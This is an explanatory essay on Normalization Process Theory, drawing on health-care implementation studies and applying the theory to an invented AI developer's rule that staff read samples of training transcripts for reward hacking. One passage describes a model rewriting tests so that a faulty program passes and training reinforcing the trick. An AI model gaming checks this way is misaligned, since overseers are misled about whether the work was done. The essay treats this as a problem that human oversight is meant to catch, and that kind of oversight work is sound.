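# Normalization Process Theory and how new practices become routine work

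## Why adopted innovations fall out of use, and the theory built to explain it

Normalization Process Theory (NPT) is a sociological theory of how a new way of working becomes, or fails to become, an ordinary part of people's jobs. Carl May, Tracy Finch and colleagues, most of them at British universities, developed it from studies of health care between about 2000 and 2009, and May and others have continued to revise it. Researchers use it mainly to plan and evaluate changes in health services. Its subject is practices, which are recurring ways of doing a piece of work, with their tools, roles and rules. In NPT, a practice is "normal" once it is routine, whatever the wider public thinks of it.

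### The telemedicine puzzle

The theory grew out of research on telemedicine, the delivery of medical care at a distance. *Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (May, Mair and colleagues, 2009) describes telemedicine systems that did not become part of routine care, even though health services had apparently adopted them widely, they had significant political and material support, and professionals were well disposed towards them. A lack of money, backing from above or goodwill among staff, which people tend to blame when a project fails, could not explain these cases.

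*Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices* (May and Finch, 2009) takes its running example from teledermatology, a branch of telemedicine. Dermatologists were to diagnose skin conditions from digital images instead of seeing patients in person. The service ran into problems that a count of the hospitals that had bought the equipment would not have shown. Dermatologists lost the knowledge of the patient that they had gained from meeting face to face, struggled to make sense of the images, and became less confident in remote diagnosis over time. The service also added work to specialist clinics and complicated their funding.

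In 2007 Finch, Mair and May, in *Teledermatology in the U.K. Lessons in service innovation*, described a decade of attempts to introduce teledermatology that had led to little routine use. They had followed twelve services between 1997 and 2005 and drew on 68 interviews, according to *A Review of Telehealth Service Implementation Frameworks*. The successful services had acknowledged their risks and built in safeguards, and their staff closely monitored effects and outcomes instead of relying on formal scientific evaluation. In March 2007 the British Journal of Dermatology published *Has teledermatology in the U.K. finally failed?* Efforts to introduce it continue, and NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap* now sets out steps to speed them up. Making telecare routine also remains difficult in Norway, where *Quality Challenges in Municipal Telecare Call Center Services* (March 2026) found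 it "not yet fully normalized".

May and colleagues separated three things that people often conflate in everyday talk, so that they could describe what had and had not happened in such cases. Implementation is the organized work of bringing a practice into use, such as buying cameras, writing referral rules and training nurses. Embedding, or normalization, is the process by which the practice becomes (or does not become) a routine part of everyday work. Integration is the process by which people keep an embedded practice going across an organization over time. A clinic can complete every item in its implementation plan without the practice becoming routine, and a practice that one enthusiastic team has embedded can still disappear when the team moves on.

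### How the theory grew

The early results were lists of conditions for normalization. *Why do telemedicine systems fail to normalize as stable models* (2003) pooled interviews, observations and documents from two British research groups, covering more than 600 episodes of data collection. It identified four necessary conditions and concluded that a system was likely to fail if any of them was absent. *Understanding the Normalization of Telemedicine Services through Qualitative Evaluation* (May, Harrison and colleagues, 2003) drew on three studies with data going back to 1997 and also identified four conditions, all of which must be met. A service needs a local or national policy sponsor and organizational structures that make it a legitimate way of delivering care. The people involved have to form a fairly cohesive group with settled roles, and clinicians have to be able to fit the system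 into their own procedures.

These observations were useful but explained little, as May and colleagues later conceded. A manager could learn from them that clinicians must cooperate, but not how wary clinicians come to do so.

The next step was the Normalization Process Model. May (2006), in *A rational model for assessing and evaluating complex interventions in health care*, derived it from 23 qualitative studies carried out between 1995 and 2005 in British primary care and the services around it. He no longer asked only about telemedicine. His subject was the "complex intervention", by which he meant any new or modified technique, technology or form of organization. The model has four factors, and all of them concern the doing of the work:

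- how well the intervention fits the encounter between professional and patient
- whether people trust the knowledge behind it and one another's use of it
- whether it suits an agreed division of labour
- whether the organization can resource it and fit it to what it already does.

May acknowledged that the data centred on chronic illness in one country's health service, that he did the last stage of interpretation alone, and that he saw no obvious way to verify such work while it was under way. He compared the model with telemedicine services whose outcomes he already knew, but a good fit there is weak evidence because the model was built partly from telemedicine data.

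In *Understanding the implementation of complex interventions in health care* (2007), May, Finch and colleagues restated the model for a wider readership. Researchers meanwhile tried it out in studies of e-health, telecare and the running of a large randomized trial. They found that it explained what helped or hindered people in carrying out a practice. It did not explain how a practice becomes a coherent, recognizable whole, how people come to join in, or how they judge the results. In 2009 May and Finch added a mechanism for each of these gaps, kept the earlier model intact as a fourth mechanism, collective action, and reworded the whole theory to apply beyond health care. They claimed that the theory now merited formal testing, which was already under way but had not yet produced results.

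NPT next expanded to include context. May (2013), in *Towards a general theory of implementation*, linked it to other work in sociology and psychology and proposed four constructs: capability, contribution, capacity and potential. Capability concerns what people can do with a new practice, and contribution concerns what they actually do. Capacity and potential cover the social and mental resources they draw on. Further work in 2016 added the idea that some interventions adapt to their users and some settings adjust to accommodate interventions, while others do not.

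By then the theory was scattered across many papers. *Normalisation Process Theory* (May, Finch and Rapley, 2026) brings it together for the first time. May, Finch and Rapley complain, with some justice, that researchers use the 2009 mechanisms but overlook the work on context, or hand out the theory's questionnaire without understanding the propositions behind it. Their paper appeared on 30 June 2026 in NIHR Open Research, which publishes articles before peer review, and the journal listed it that day as awaiting review. Its new formulations are therefore best taken as their current proposal, whereas the core of the theory has been in peer-reviewed journals since 2009.

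### What the theory claims

In its 2009 form NPT consists of three propositions. In plain words:

1. Practices become routine because people work, individually and together, to carry them out.
2. That work runs through four mechanisms, and circumstances can help or hinder each of them.
3. A practice lasts only as long as people keep investing in it.

The third proposition conflicts most with how organizations run projects. A project has an end date, after which the people who pushed it through move on to other work. If the proposition is right, their departure endangers the practice even when everything has gone well. May, Finch and Rapley make the strong claim that embedding is never completely achieved.

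A mechanism, as NPT uses the word, is a process that brings about some change in a concrete system or prevents it. The four mechanisms are kinds of work:

- Coherence is the work of understanding what a new practice is, how it differs from current work and why it is worth doing.
- Cognitive participation is the work of getting people to commit to the practice and keeping them committed.
- Collective action is the work of carrying out the practice under real conditions.
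- Reflexive monitoring is the work of judging the practice's effects and changing it in response.

Each of the four kinds of work has four components, sixteen in all. The order of the four kinds is only a convenience. May and Finch insist that they can happen at the same time and that the relations between them are not linear. For example, staff who conclude that a practice does no good may stop carrying it out, and may begin to doubt that it ever made sense.

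The 2026 paper rewords the propositions. May, Finch and Rapley now begin with the conditions in which people act, because without them the theory cannot explain why the same intervention succeeds in one place and fails in another. The second proposition still concerns the four mechanisms. The third connects people's continuing effort, which they call "continuous translational action", with the outcomes of implementation. The text needs another edit because the first proposition refers to "enabled agency" in one passage and "embedded agency" in others, which are different ideas.

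NPT's developers describe it as a middle-range theory, a term from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Such a theory is abstract enough to apply in many settings, but it addresses a limited question and does not propose general laws of society. Researchers can derive hypotheses from it and test them against evidence. Merton also expected its users to state the limits of their knowledge.

NPT is limited to explaining how deliberate work in formal organizations turns a practice into routine. May and Finch exclude unplanned customs and the kind of informal practices that produce fashions. They do not claim absolute predictive power, but they think researchers should be able to estimate a practice's chances of becoming routine in a given setting. May, Finch and Rapley add that NPT is not a theory of individual behaviour change, large technological transitions or the reform of whole health systems,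 and they point readers to other theories for each.

### Spread, attitudes and work

The best-known rival account is Everett Rogers's theory, Diffusion of Innovations. It explains how a new idea or tool spreads through a population, and its users focus particularly on early adopters and the champions who promote the innovation. In this theory, routine use is the final stage. May objected that much change in health care is ordered from above, so the people who must live with it never decided to adopt it. He also argued that clinicians rework what they receive to suit local needs, and that a practice runs into trouble if it leaves them no room to do so. He therefore looked at ordinary users and the conditions in which they work. Telemedicine had apparently already spread, and the puzzle was what happened next.

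Psychologists start instead with the individual. In the Theory of Planned Behaviour, the leading example, attitudes and related beliefs shape a person's intentions, and intentions shape what the person does. May and Finch cite meta-analyses in which such theories explain up to 25 per cent of the variance in outcomes in prospective studies of behaviour change. They accept that individual intentions matter but regard them as insufficient to explain what groups do. A dermatologist may fully intend to diagnose from images, but whether she does also depends on the quality of the pictures, the clinic's timetable, the nurse's training and the budget.

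This argument is convincing for telemedicine, where part of the puzzle was that clinicians were willing, but less convincing as a general verdict on attitude theories. Explaining a quarter of the variance is respectable in social science, and May and Finch had no comparable figure for NPT.

The theories also do not need to compete. In 2006 May wrote that he did not intend his model as a competitor to Rogers's or to psychological models, and twenty years later May, Finch and Rapley recommend a psychological model for the individual behaviour that NPT leaves aside. The choice of theory depends on the problem. Diffusion theory is the natural place to start if few clinics have heard of a new test. NPT has more to offer if they have all heard of it, approve of it and own the equipment but do not use it.

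### How developers train and release AI models

May and Finch meant their theory to apply beyond health care, and they mention business processes in firms as one of its subjects. A company that trains and releases large AI models is within the theory's stated scope because it is a formal organization where people deliberately introduce new practices. Applying the theory there is still an inference, since the studies behind it come from clinics and hospitals, and a software company differs from both in the speed of its work and in how often its tools change.

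A developer usually begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. This model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training shapes its behaviour, and much of this is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One stretch of this training is called a run. A transcript is the written record of one attempt, including what the model wrote and which tools it used. A large run produces far more transcripts than a team of people could read.

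Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. One team passes a checkpoint to another for more training or for evaluation, which means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators may test how well it writes software, for instance, or whether it would help someone make a weapon. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. In practice the stages overlap, with several runs going at once and evaluators testing checkpoints that other staff are still training.

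Many AI developers publish a system card with each new model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also have a safety framework, a written policy for successive models that sets out which safeguards are required at dangerous levels of capability. Staff support these documents with safety procedures, the repeatable checks and rules they use to try to reduce a model's risk during training or release. These procedures can lapse even while the policy stays in force for years.

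In an invented example, a developer's safety team is worried about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. A model told to make a faulty program pass its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the fault in place. This would earn the same score as an honest repair, but a person who reads the transcript can often spot the trick. Since training reinforces whatever scores well, the model may learn to do this more often, and the next run then starts from a checkpoint that already has the behavior. The safety team therefore proposes a rule that after every reinforcement-learning run, someone must read a sample of the transcripts for reward hacking before anyone passes the checkpoint on.

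In this invented company, the head of research approves the rule and finds money for it. The engineers who manage the runs think it is sensible. Two members of the safety team read the first sample themselves, find a handful of rewritten tests and send round a note. Their colleagues read the note with interest. The rule now has the funds, senior support and willing professionals that British telemedicine had. But the safety team has not yet decided who will read the transcripts when its own members are busy, how many transcripts make a fair sample, or who may hold back a checkpoint when another team is waiting for it.

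## Coherence: making sense of the new practice

Everyone at the invented company approves of the transcript-review rule, but they may understand it differently. An engineer could see it as a formality, and a researcher as something she already does. Coherence is the work of finding and resolving these differences. In May and Finch's account, a practice is coherent because people share ideas about its meaning, its uses and the skills it takes. Without those ideas, they cannot explain the practice to a colleague or carry it out in a recognizable way.

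*Translational framework for implementation evaluation and research* (May, Albers and colleagues, 2022) includes planning in coherence because people also have to work out which activities the practice will need. One of its examples is software that guides staff who answer urgent-care calls. Staff at three sites agreed that the software suited their work, but how they understood it depended on their experience of handling calls and on ideas from well outside the call centre, such as the need to ration care. Training in the software alone would not have given them that experience or those ideas.

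### The four components

Enhanced Recovery After Surgery is a programme of around twenty measures, such as giving patients carbohydrates before an operation and getting them out of bed soon after it. In *Using the Normalization Process Theory to qualitatively explore sense-making in implementation*, Sutton, Herbert and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 staff about the programme at one British teaching hospital. They focused on coherence, and their interviews include examples of all four of its components.

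Differentiation is the work of telling the new practice apart from current work. Staff in thoracic surgery could name changes, such as feeding patients on their return from the operation and managing pain differently. A clinician in head and neck surgery thought the programme had mostly formalized what the team already did. Both may have been right, since the departments had different practices before the programme.

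Communal specification is the work of agreeing, as a group, what the practice is for and what it consists of. At this hospital, staff from different professions did much of this work in planning meetings, where they settled the protocols together. Bracher and May, in *Implementing and Embedding Health*, emphasise the division of labour more. For example, a general practice team adopting electronic health records can agree entirely about the aim without having decided who will enter the information and who will retrieve it.

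Individual specification is the work each person does to understand what the practice requires of them. Bracher and May give the example of staff who recruit patients to a clinical trial and must know exactly how to obtain informed consent. In the surgical programme, one interviewee said that the team preparing patients for operations did not know its role, or whether the programme was going ahead.

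Internalization is the work of coming to see the practice as worth doing. Most interviewees believed in enhanced recovery, often because of published evidence or because they thought it helped patients. A member of the head and neck staff was less sure, saying that from some perspectives it was "just another document to fill in".

People can succeed at one component and fail at another. For example, the dermatologists May and Finch describe had agreed that an image was good enough for diagnosis, but their shared description left out what each used to learn from meeting the patient.

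### Shared decision making in three hospital teams

People who believe they already follow a practice have little reason to change. According to *Normalisation Process Theory*, nurses in WISE, an English trial of support for people with long-term conditions, thought they already worked in the way the trial proposed. The British programme MAGIC aimed to make shared decision making routine, so that clinicians and patients would choose treatments together, using the evidence and the patient's own preferences. Many hospital staff in the programme also thought they already did this.

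In *Patchy ‘coherence’*, Lloyd, Joseph-Williams and colleagues (2013) evaluated the MAGIC programme in three hospital teams, which dealt with breast cancer, head and neck cancer, and tonsillectomy in children. Hospital staff attended workshops, one of which used simulated consultations. Some helped to develop Option Grids, brief comparisons of treatments for use during an appointment. Patients filled in questionnaires that tested whether they understood their options, and the teams met every six months to look at the results. The programme's staff also sought visible support from hospital boards.

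Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 31 of the 35 professionals they invited, 23 of them twice, for a total of 54 interviews. They held the first round nine months into the 18-month programme and the second at 15 months. In the first round they asked what had changed most. In the second they also asked whether people were adopting shared decision making and, if not, why not. Two researchers independently sorted the transcripts under NPT's mechanisms and components.

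At nine months, members of the same team gave conflicting accounts. Some said they had always involved patients in decisions, while a head and neck consultant thought the team should help people towards the decision it judged best. These differences had caused little trouble in the early months because hardly anyone had noticed them.

By the second round, people had learned from the workshops that shared decision making meant setting out the options and asking patients to weigh them, which is more than the general idea of involving patients. One breast cancer nurse had begun by thinking "we do that anyway" and now thought that the team had not done it well. Some of her colleagues rejected the principle once they understood it. A consultant said he was surprised to find "polarized views" among people with much the same training. Better explanation had increased understanding but reduced agreement,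 which suggests that coherence is not just a matter of clear communication.

Nurses came to use Option Grids and the patient questionnaires routinely in the breast cancer and tonsillectomy clinics, but the programme could not introduce them in the head and neck team. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that coherence appeared to be the prerequisite for making shared decision making routine. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they also report that the programme did not achieve coherence across the whole of every team, and that the tools became routine where sympathetic nurses took charge of them. Having such nurses in charge may be enough to make a form and a questionnaire routine, but not to change what a consultant says to a patient. The head and neck team also lacked a clinician to drive the work, as one of its consultants complained, so disagreement about the purpose may not fully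 explain why the tools were not introduced there.

The findings also call for caution because the interviewer had spent months helping the teams carry out the programme, which may have influenced what people told her. Lloyd and colleagues consider her involvement a strength, and the interviews do read as candid. Those who did not take part were probably more critical, and the evaluation has no data from patients. The researchers looked for material that would not fit NPT and found none, but this was a weak test because NPT has sixteen broad components that material could fit.

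The boundary of coherence is also not always clear. Lloyd and colleagues counted staff involvement in designing the tools as cognitive participation, whereas Sutton and colleagues counted the meetings in which staff shaped protocols as communal specification, which is part of coherence. A single meeting can involve both, so the number of coherence problems a study finds depends partly on how the researchers classify their material.

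Members of the MAGIC team were later more hopeful about shared decision making. In *Implementing shared decision making in the NHS*, Joseph-Williams, Lloyd and colleagues (2017) argue that the practice can become routine with the right support, though they still think attitudes must shift at all levels.

### Why the work continues

People learn what a practice means partly by doing it, so a project team cannot fully establish coherence by explaining the practice and checking that everyone understands it before work starts. A nurse in the tonsillectomy clinic had expected the Option Grid to make appointments much longer. When she used it, she found that it did not, because she went through it while she was talking to the parents anyway.

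Understanding of a new practice can also fade. In the enhanced recovery programme, special funding paid for staff to collect data, such as how long patients stayed in hospital, and report it to the wards. The reports stopped when the money ran out. One interviewee said that people sometimes forget the benefits and that reminders make a real difference. Some of the programme's early champions left and the hospital did not replace them, and some who remained began to doubt that the hospital was serious about the programme. Sutton and colleagues did not follow staff over time, so the only evidence of this decline is what people told them.

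How often people use a practice also affects how they make sense of it. The thoracic and colorectal departments put every surgical patient on the programme, and most of the staff interviewed there regarded it as the normal standard of care. The head and neck department used it for only one procedure, and some of its staff had trouble telling which patients were on it. One manager there described having to remember to get out different paperwork.

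For these reasons, May, Finch and Rapley say in *Normalisation Process Theory* that coherence needs ongoing maintenance. They say that changes in staff, in the organization and in the practice itself can erode it. The last is easy to overlook, since a team may improve a procedure and leave everyone else with an explanation of the old version. Losing coherence then weakens the other kinds of work, because people cannot recruit colleagues to a practice they cannot explain, or judge its effects against criteria they never agreed on.

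### A risk framework read from different roles

A recent study of AI governance bears on individual specification, although no human staff took part in it. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives organizations a common language for governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. In the preprint *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) asked why organizations can know and use such a framework without governing any better.

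They gave the framework to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 and had it answer as an employee of a consumer lender. It played four roles: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the "system owner", who represents the people closest to the system's everyday use. Each role dealt with two AI systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant for the underwriters who assess applications. Each system was tested with three problems: a poorly justified adverse decision, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff gradually coming to rely too much on the system. GPT-5.5 answered each of the 24 combinations five times, and a language model scored all 120 answers against a fixed rubric.

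All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work that someone in that role could do, and identifying who was responsible for what. The roles differed on a further requirement, that the work be useful at another level of the organization and connect to someone with the authority to act. All 30 of the enterprise executive's answers met it, as did 18 of the line executive's, 6 of the middle manager's and 3 of the system owner's. At the top of the organization, the framework was a basis for deciding how much risk to accept, where to put resources and when to stop using a system. At lower levels, it became controls, monitoring routines and documentation, which often led to no decision.

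The framework also suited the risk model better than the assistant. The scorer found a full fit in all 60 answers about the risk model but in only 33 of the 60 about the assistant, where much of the risk lay in how underwriters relied on it. Only 22 of the 120 answers contained a convincing case that anyone's risk would fall, and 17 of those were about the risk model.

Simons and Broniatowski do not use NPT, but in its terms their simulated staff achieved individual specification and still fell short, which would suggest that knowing one's own part is not enough. However, the design more or less guaranteed individual specification, because the prompt named the role, supplied the framework and instructed the model to apply it. A simulated manager cannot leave the document unread or reply that her department already does all this. The simulated staff also did not talk to one another, so they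 could not disagree about what the framework was for.

Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that their simulated staff knew the organization unusually well, and argue that this makes the test conservative, since real employees would do worse. That argument is reasonable for the findings about understanding, but weaker for the differences between roles, which may reflect what GPT-5.5 associates with job titles. The rubric also gave credit for links to authority, which an executive has almost by definition. Simons and Broniatowski claim only that their statistics describe the output of this simulation. They do not present the rubric as a validated measure, and they propose repeating the exercise with people. Until someone does, the study is only a source of hypotheses about real lenders and, less directly, about companies that train AI models.

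### The transcript-review rule

If the hospital findings carry over to the invented developer, three of its employees would each have something different to understand.

The researcher designs the model's training tasks. She already opens a few transcripts when a score climbs suspiciously fast, so she is the most likely to say that she does this anyway. She would need to see that the rule also covers runs that look healthy, because a model that picks up a trick gradually can produce an ordinary rise in its score.

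She would also need to agree with the others on the purpose, because it determines which transcripts to read. The highest-scoring attempts are the best ones to read for finding faults in the scoring program. The safety team wants to know how common reward hacking is, which requires a random sample. The release manager wants a record that will support a statement in the system card, so he needs the same method every time. If they never discuss this, the researcher may read ten top-scoring attempts and honestly tell the release manager that she has reviewed the run.

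For the infrastructure engineer, who keeps the runs going and moves the checkpoints, the rule changes what counts as a finished run. He is used to a run ending when the computers stop, but now it ends when a reader has reported, and until then he has to keep complete, human-readable transcripts. The rule might seem worthwhile to him if he has ever had to repeat weeks of training from an old checkpoint because somebody found a fault late.

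The release manager may never open a transcript, but he has to understand what he can conclude from a clean report. Suppose a reader checks 200 transcripts, chosen at random from a run of a million, and finds no reward hacking. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or some 15,000 transcripts, even if the reader missed nothing. If the manager concludes that the model does not cheat, he has misunderstood the practice, even if he firmly supports it.

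Explaining all this could reduce support for the rule, as happened in the hospital teams. The researcher may have approved of it when she thought it meant occasional reading, and may object once she realizes that a bad sample could hold up her checkpoint. The safety team would do better to hear that objection early than on the day a checkpoint is held up and another team is waiting. One round of explanation also wouldn't be enough. An engineer who joins six months later may know only that checkpoints wait for a sign-off. If the company by then uses another model to screen the transcripts first, even the people who wrote the rule will have to work out again what the human reader is for.

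## Cognitive participation: who commits to the work

Once the safety team has explained its rule, the researcher, the engineer and the release manager know what it would mean for them, but none of them has yet promised to read a transcript. Cognitive participation is the work of getting people to make and keep such commitments. Despite the name, this work is mostly social, since people have to ask, persuade, assign and remind one another. In *Normalisation Process Theory*, May, Finch and Rapley argue that a practice will fail if the people who must carry it out have not committed to it, however well they understand it.

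### The four components

Initiation means that somebody drives the practice forward. Staff can be willing to use a practice even when nobody is doing this. In *Implementation of an Online Mental Health Website*, a survey of staff in services for people with psychosis, cognitive participation scored best of the four mechanisms. Most staff saw the website as part of their role and were open to using it. But initiation scored worst of the four components of cognitive participation, apparently because staff were unsure who was responsible for promoting the website.

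Enrolment means that other people join and rearrange their own work to contribute. This was difficult in a programme to prevent delirium, according to *Implementation context, mechanisms and outcomes of a transitional care intervention*. Heads of department took an early interest, and champions helped start the programme. But emails went unanswered, and leaders in two of the participating groups of wards or hospitals limited what the champions could do.

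Legitimation is the work of getting people to accept that the practice is properly part of their job and that they are the right people to do it. Activation is the work of keeping people involved after the launch, when they have to work out what the practice needs to continue. Both were problems for the Swedish health staff and managers interviewed about prescribing exercise in *Barriers and implementation strategies for physical activity on prescription (PAP)*. Nobody had formal responsibility for the prescriptions, and running the work as a series of projects made it harder to sustain.

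*Evaluation of a learning collaborative on team-based care* (Thies, Schiessl and colleagues, 2025) analysed weekly calls that the coaches of teams at 13 health centres held with their mentors. Most teams needed three to four months to establish enough coherence and cognitive participation, even with a coach.

### Approval without participation

It is easy to endorse a practice without ever taking part in it. In MOVE, an Australian trial of screening for domestic violence, more than 95 per cent of nurses thought the work important, but heavy workloads limited how consistently they did it. Approval from senior managers does not guarantee that staff will take part either. Local health managers committed themselves to the WISE trial, but many nurses did not regard its methods as part of their job.

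The OSCARSS trial, in a British stroke organization, had support at every level but still had problems. Staff were supposed to help carers, the relatives and friends who look after stroke survivors, work out what support they themselves needed. The carer would fill in a form, discuss it with a staff member away from the stroke survivor, and write a plan. The trial recruited 414 carers across 35 groups of services and found no meaningful difference in outcomes such as strain and distress between services that introduced the method and those that carried on as before.

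*Challenges implementing a carer support intervention within a national stroke organisation* (Darley, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 21 carers and 31 staff and managers, 25 hours of observed training and three surveys of front-line staff. Legitimation was a problem among the carers. Staff struggled to persuade them to take part, and some did not think of themselves as carers. One staff member described a woman who would say, "I'm not his carer, I'm his wife". Many staff first suggested the private conversation during the visit, in front of the stroke survivor, which must have made it awkward for carers to accept. Front-line staff liked the idea of the method and senior leaders strongly supported it, but staff saw the training and support as coming mainly from the research team, not from their own organization.

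Legitimation was probably not the only cause. Darley and colleagues give at least as much weight to poor understanding, since staff had half a day's training or less and mostly thought the method was just the form. Visits were also already long, and the organization was losing funding. The researchers never watched staff using the method, and the response rate to their survey fell from 72 to 35 per cent, so the remaining answers may have come from the more interested staff. Still, carers in both arms of the trial described much the same support. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether the method would help carers if staff used it fully.

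### Involving the people who will use the system

If people do not see a practice as theirs, an obvious remedy is to involve them before the design is final. Zharima, Mhlanga and colleagues (2024), in *What engagement strategies are useful in facilitating the implementation of electronic health records*, examined how health services had tried to do this. Their rapid review, which is quicker and less exhaustive than a full systematic review, covered 41 qualitative and mixed-methods studies published between 2010 and June 2023. All but three were from high-income countries.

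At a Scottish teaching hospital in the review, staff compared suppliers at a workshop and helped to choose the system, and they later became its advocates. In a national programme in the United Kingdom, by contrast, hospital managers had to persuade staff to accept software that the hospital had not chosen, and national bodies withdrew the old paper systems to force people to use it. Staff valued the programme's local champions, who communicated well between clinicians and managers, but its national champions lacked credibility.

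Consulting users is of little use if nobody acts on what they say. In another study, a few selected users tested a system before launch, but the people in charge largely ignored their feedback, and the live version malfunctioned.

Zharima and colleagues conclude that health services are more likely to succeed if they involve users early, tailor training to them and stay in touch with them afterwards. This is plausible, but their evidence is only suggestive because they counted a strategy as successful if participants in the original study thought it was. People who helped to choose a system may judge it favourably.

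The reviewers used NPT to assess strategies from 16 of the more detailed studies, judging whether each strategy had achieved each of the four kinds of work. They rated cognitive participation "yes" for every strategy they listed as successful and "no" for every unsuccessful one. Because they already knew the outcomes and were using NPT to explain them, this match cannot show that commitment caused success. The ratings for coherence follow the same pattern, so they also cannot separate the effect of commitment from that of understanding.

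### When the practice depends on one person

Local champions are useful, but a practice can come to depend on them. Scobbie, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitators and "deal breakers"*, followed three Scottish rehabilitation teams introducing G-AP, a method of setting goals with stroke survivors. Of the 55 staff, 51 took the training, and 27 of the 40 who answered a question about commitment said they were very committed to using it. Over the next six months, two teams used G-AP broadly as intended. In the third it never became established, and all five sets of case notes the researchers read there showed significant inconsistencies.

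The third team had lost the nurse who did the most to promote G-AP. The consultant who led the team had missed the training because of other clinical priorities, and a physiotherapist said that people start to lose motivation if he does not support something. But the team also had to keep using other goal-setting tools, and it used G-AP only for stroke patients, though it also treated people with other neurological conditions. Some staff had to wait up to six weeks after the training to try the method. Scobbie and colleagues say only that the loss of the nurse and the leaders' competing priorities may partly explain the failure.

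A champion who stays can also become a bottleneck. In one American study in the health-record review, nurses who specialized in information technology promoted the new system, and their colleagues valued them highly. So much work then moved to these nurses that there were too few of them to do it.

May, Finch and Rapley consider cognitive participation the mechanism most sensitive to changes in staff. A replacement can learn a procedure from a manual but has to build new relationships with colleagues. *Champions as catalysts for change*, an evaluation of improvement projects in primary care, describes a workplace where one champion left and the replacement knew less. A group of other champions helped the newcomer learn and kept the existing processes going, but the change in staff still delayed new processes. According to the evaluation, turnover can also help when the person who leaves is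 highly resistant to the practice.

### Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

Technology companies began hiring people to make their AI products fairer and more accountable well before today's concern about the most capable models. Two interview studies describe what this work was like. Neither study uses NPT, so the comparison with NPT's components is an inference.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. One recalled encountering the question "Whose job is this?", which shows that the work lacked legitimation. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company formed a full-time team only after volunteers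 had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

A few organizations had done better, with review processes that spread responsibility across several teams. Even there, the work usually depended on individuals pushing for it. Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, though Rakova and colleagues do not say why.

By the time of the second study, more of this work was done by staff officially assigned to it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff. These staff generally found their coworkers agreeable, and one interviewee described everyone as happy to help. But managers had not given responsible-AI staff the authority to require changes before a launch, and had not made early reviews compulsory. Product managers controlled the time and money,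 and they resisted advice that would delay a release.

The staff had to rely on persuasion instead. One staff member found out who had the most influence in a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. The staff put the most effort into receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the practice may have reached the teams that needed it least.

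Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships all this depended on. An intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had already tried. A company can also lose its champion by leaving one person to carry the responsibility. Another interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work and later left it, expected to have to be the whistle-blower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did.

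Both studies found some of their interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and most interviewees were people trying to change things. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The two studies concern fairness and ethics across a range of companies and are best read as history, because they predate the safety frameworks published by large AI developers. A framework could give safety staff the formal authority that these interviewees lacked, but it would not by itself lead an engineer to see reading transcripts as part of his job.

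### Starting the transcript review and keeping it going

If these findings carry over to the invented developer, choosing who starts the review is hard. The obvious candidate is the member of the safety team who wrote the rule. She knows what reward hacking looks like, but she has no authority over the engineers' time and, like the national champions for health records, may have little standing with them. The head of research has the authority but won't be there when someone has to hold back a checkpoint. The researcher has the standing but also a personal interest in a clean report.

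The rule's author and the researcher could start it together, and the head of research could say in advance that checkpoints will wait for the report. The author and researcher could have the engineers apply a draft definition of reward hacking to old transcripts, and could then revise it where the engineers found it unclear.

Next they have to decide who does the reading. If each of 200 transcripts takes five minutes, one review takes nearly 17 hours, or about two working days. If the safety team does it all, the engineers can keep approving of the rule without taking part. If it is everyone's job, each person may assume someone else has done it. A rota could give each run a named reader and a deputy, neither of whom designed the tasks for that run. The company would have to count those two days as part of the reader's job in its schedules and performance reviews. Otherwise the reader would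 be in much the same position as the volunteers of 2019. Readers would also need the right to hold back a checkpoint without first persuading the team waiting for it.

Then the author takes a job elsewhere. The written rule is still there, but she settled doubtful cases, reminded the next reader and knew which engineer to call. Moving her to another team in a reorganization would do similar damage. The review has a better chance if two other people have already led it, and if responsibility for it belongs to a post that the company has to fill when she leaves. Before she resigns, the company could test how much depends on her by keeping her out of the review for a month while training continues. Her manager could see whether anyone still reads the transcripts.

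## Collective action: doing the work under ordinary conditions

Collective action is the work of carrying out a practice under ordinary conditions. Suppose the invented company has found a reader for its next transcript review, and her manager has counted the hours as part of her job. She still has to read the transcripts, perhaps in a week when two runs finish late and another team wants the checkpoint by Thursday. In *Normalisation Process Theory*, May, Finch and Rapley count the informal and often invisible work of fitting new tasks around local constraints and existing jobs as part of collective action.

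Much of this work is coordination. In their 2022 coding manual, a guide to sorting interview material under the theory's headings, May and colleagues give the example of point-of-care testing, in which staff test a patient's blood on the spot. Somebody has to decide which tests the patient needs, tell the others, take the blood, run the tests, read the results, pass them on and decide what to do. Staff divided these tasks according to who had the skills and who was free, and relied on close teamwork to finish each one in time.

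### The four components

The four components of collective action are the factors in May's 2006 model, so they are the oldest part of the theory. For each one, May stated a proposition about what makes a practice more likely to become routine.

Interactional workability is how well a practice fits the task people are doing when they use it. A new practice can change what a medical appointment is supposed to achieve, what the doctor and patient may properly deal with, who does what, and how much they can do in the time. May proposed that a practice is more likely to become routine if it makes these things easier to manage.

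Relational integration is how far people trust the knowledge behind the practice, one another's use of it, and the results. A doctor who acts on a blood test has to believe that the test is sound and that the nurse did it properly. May requires only that the practice maintain existing trust.

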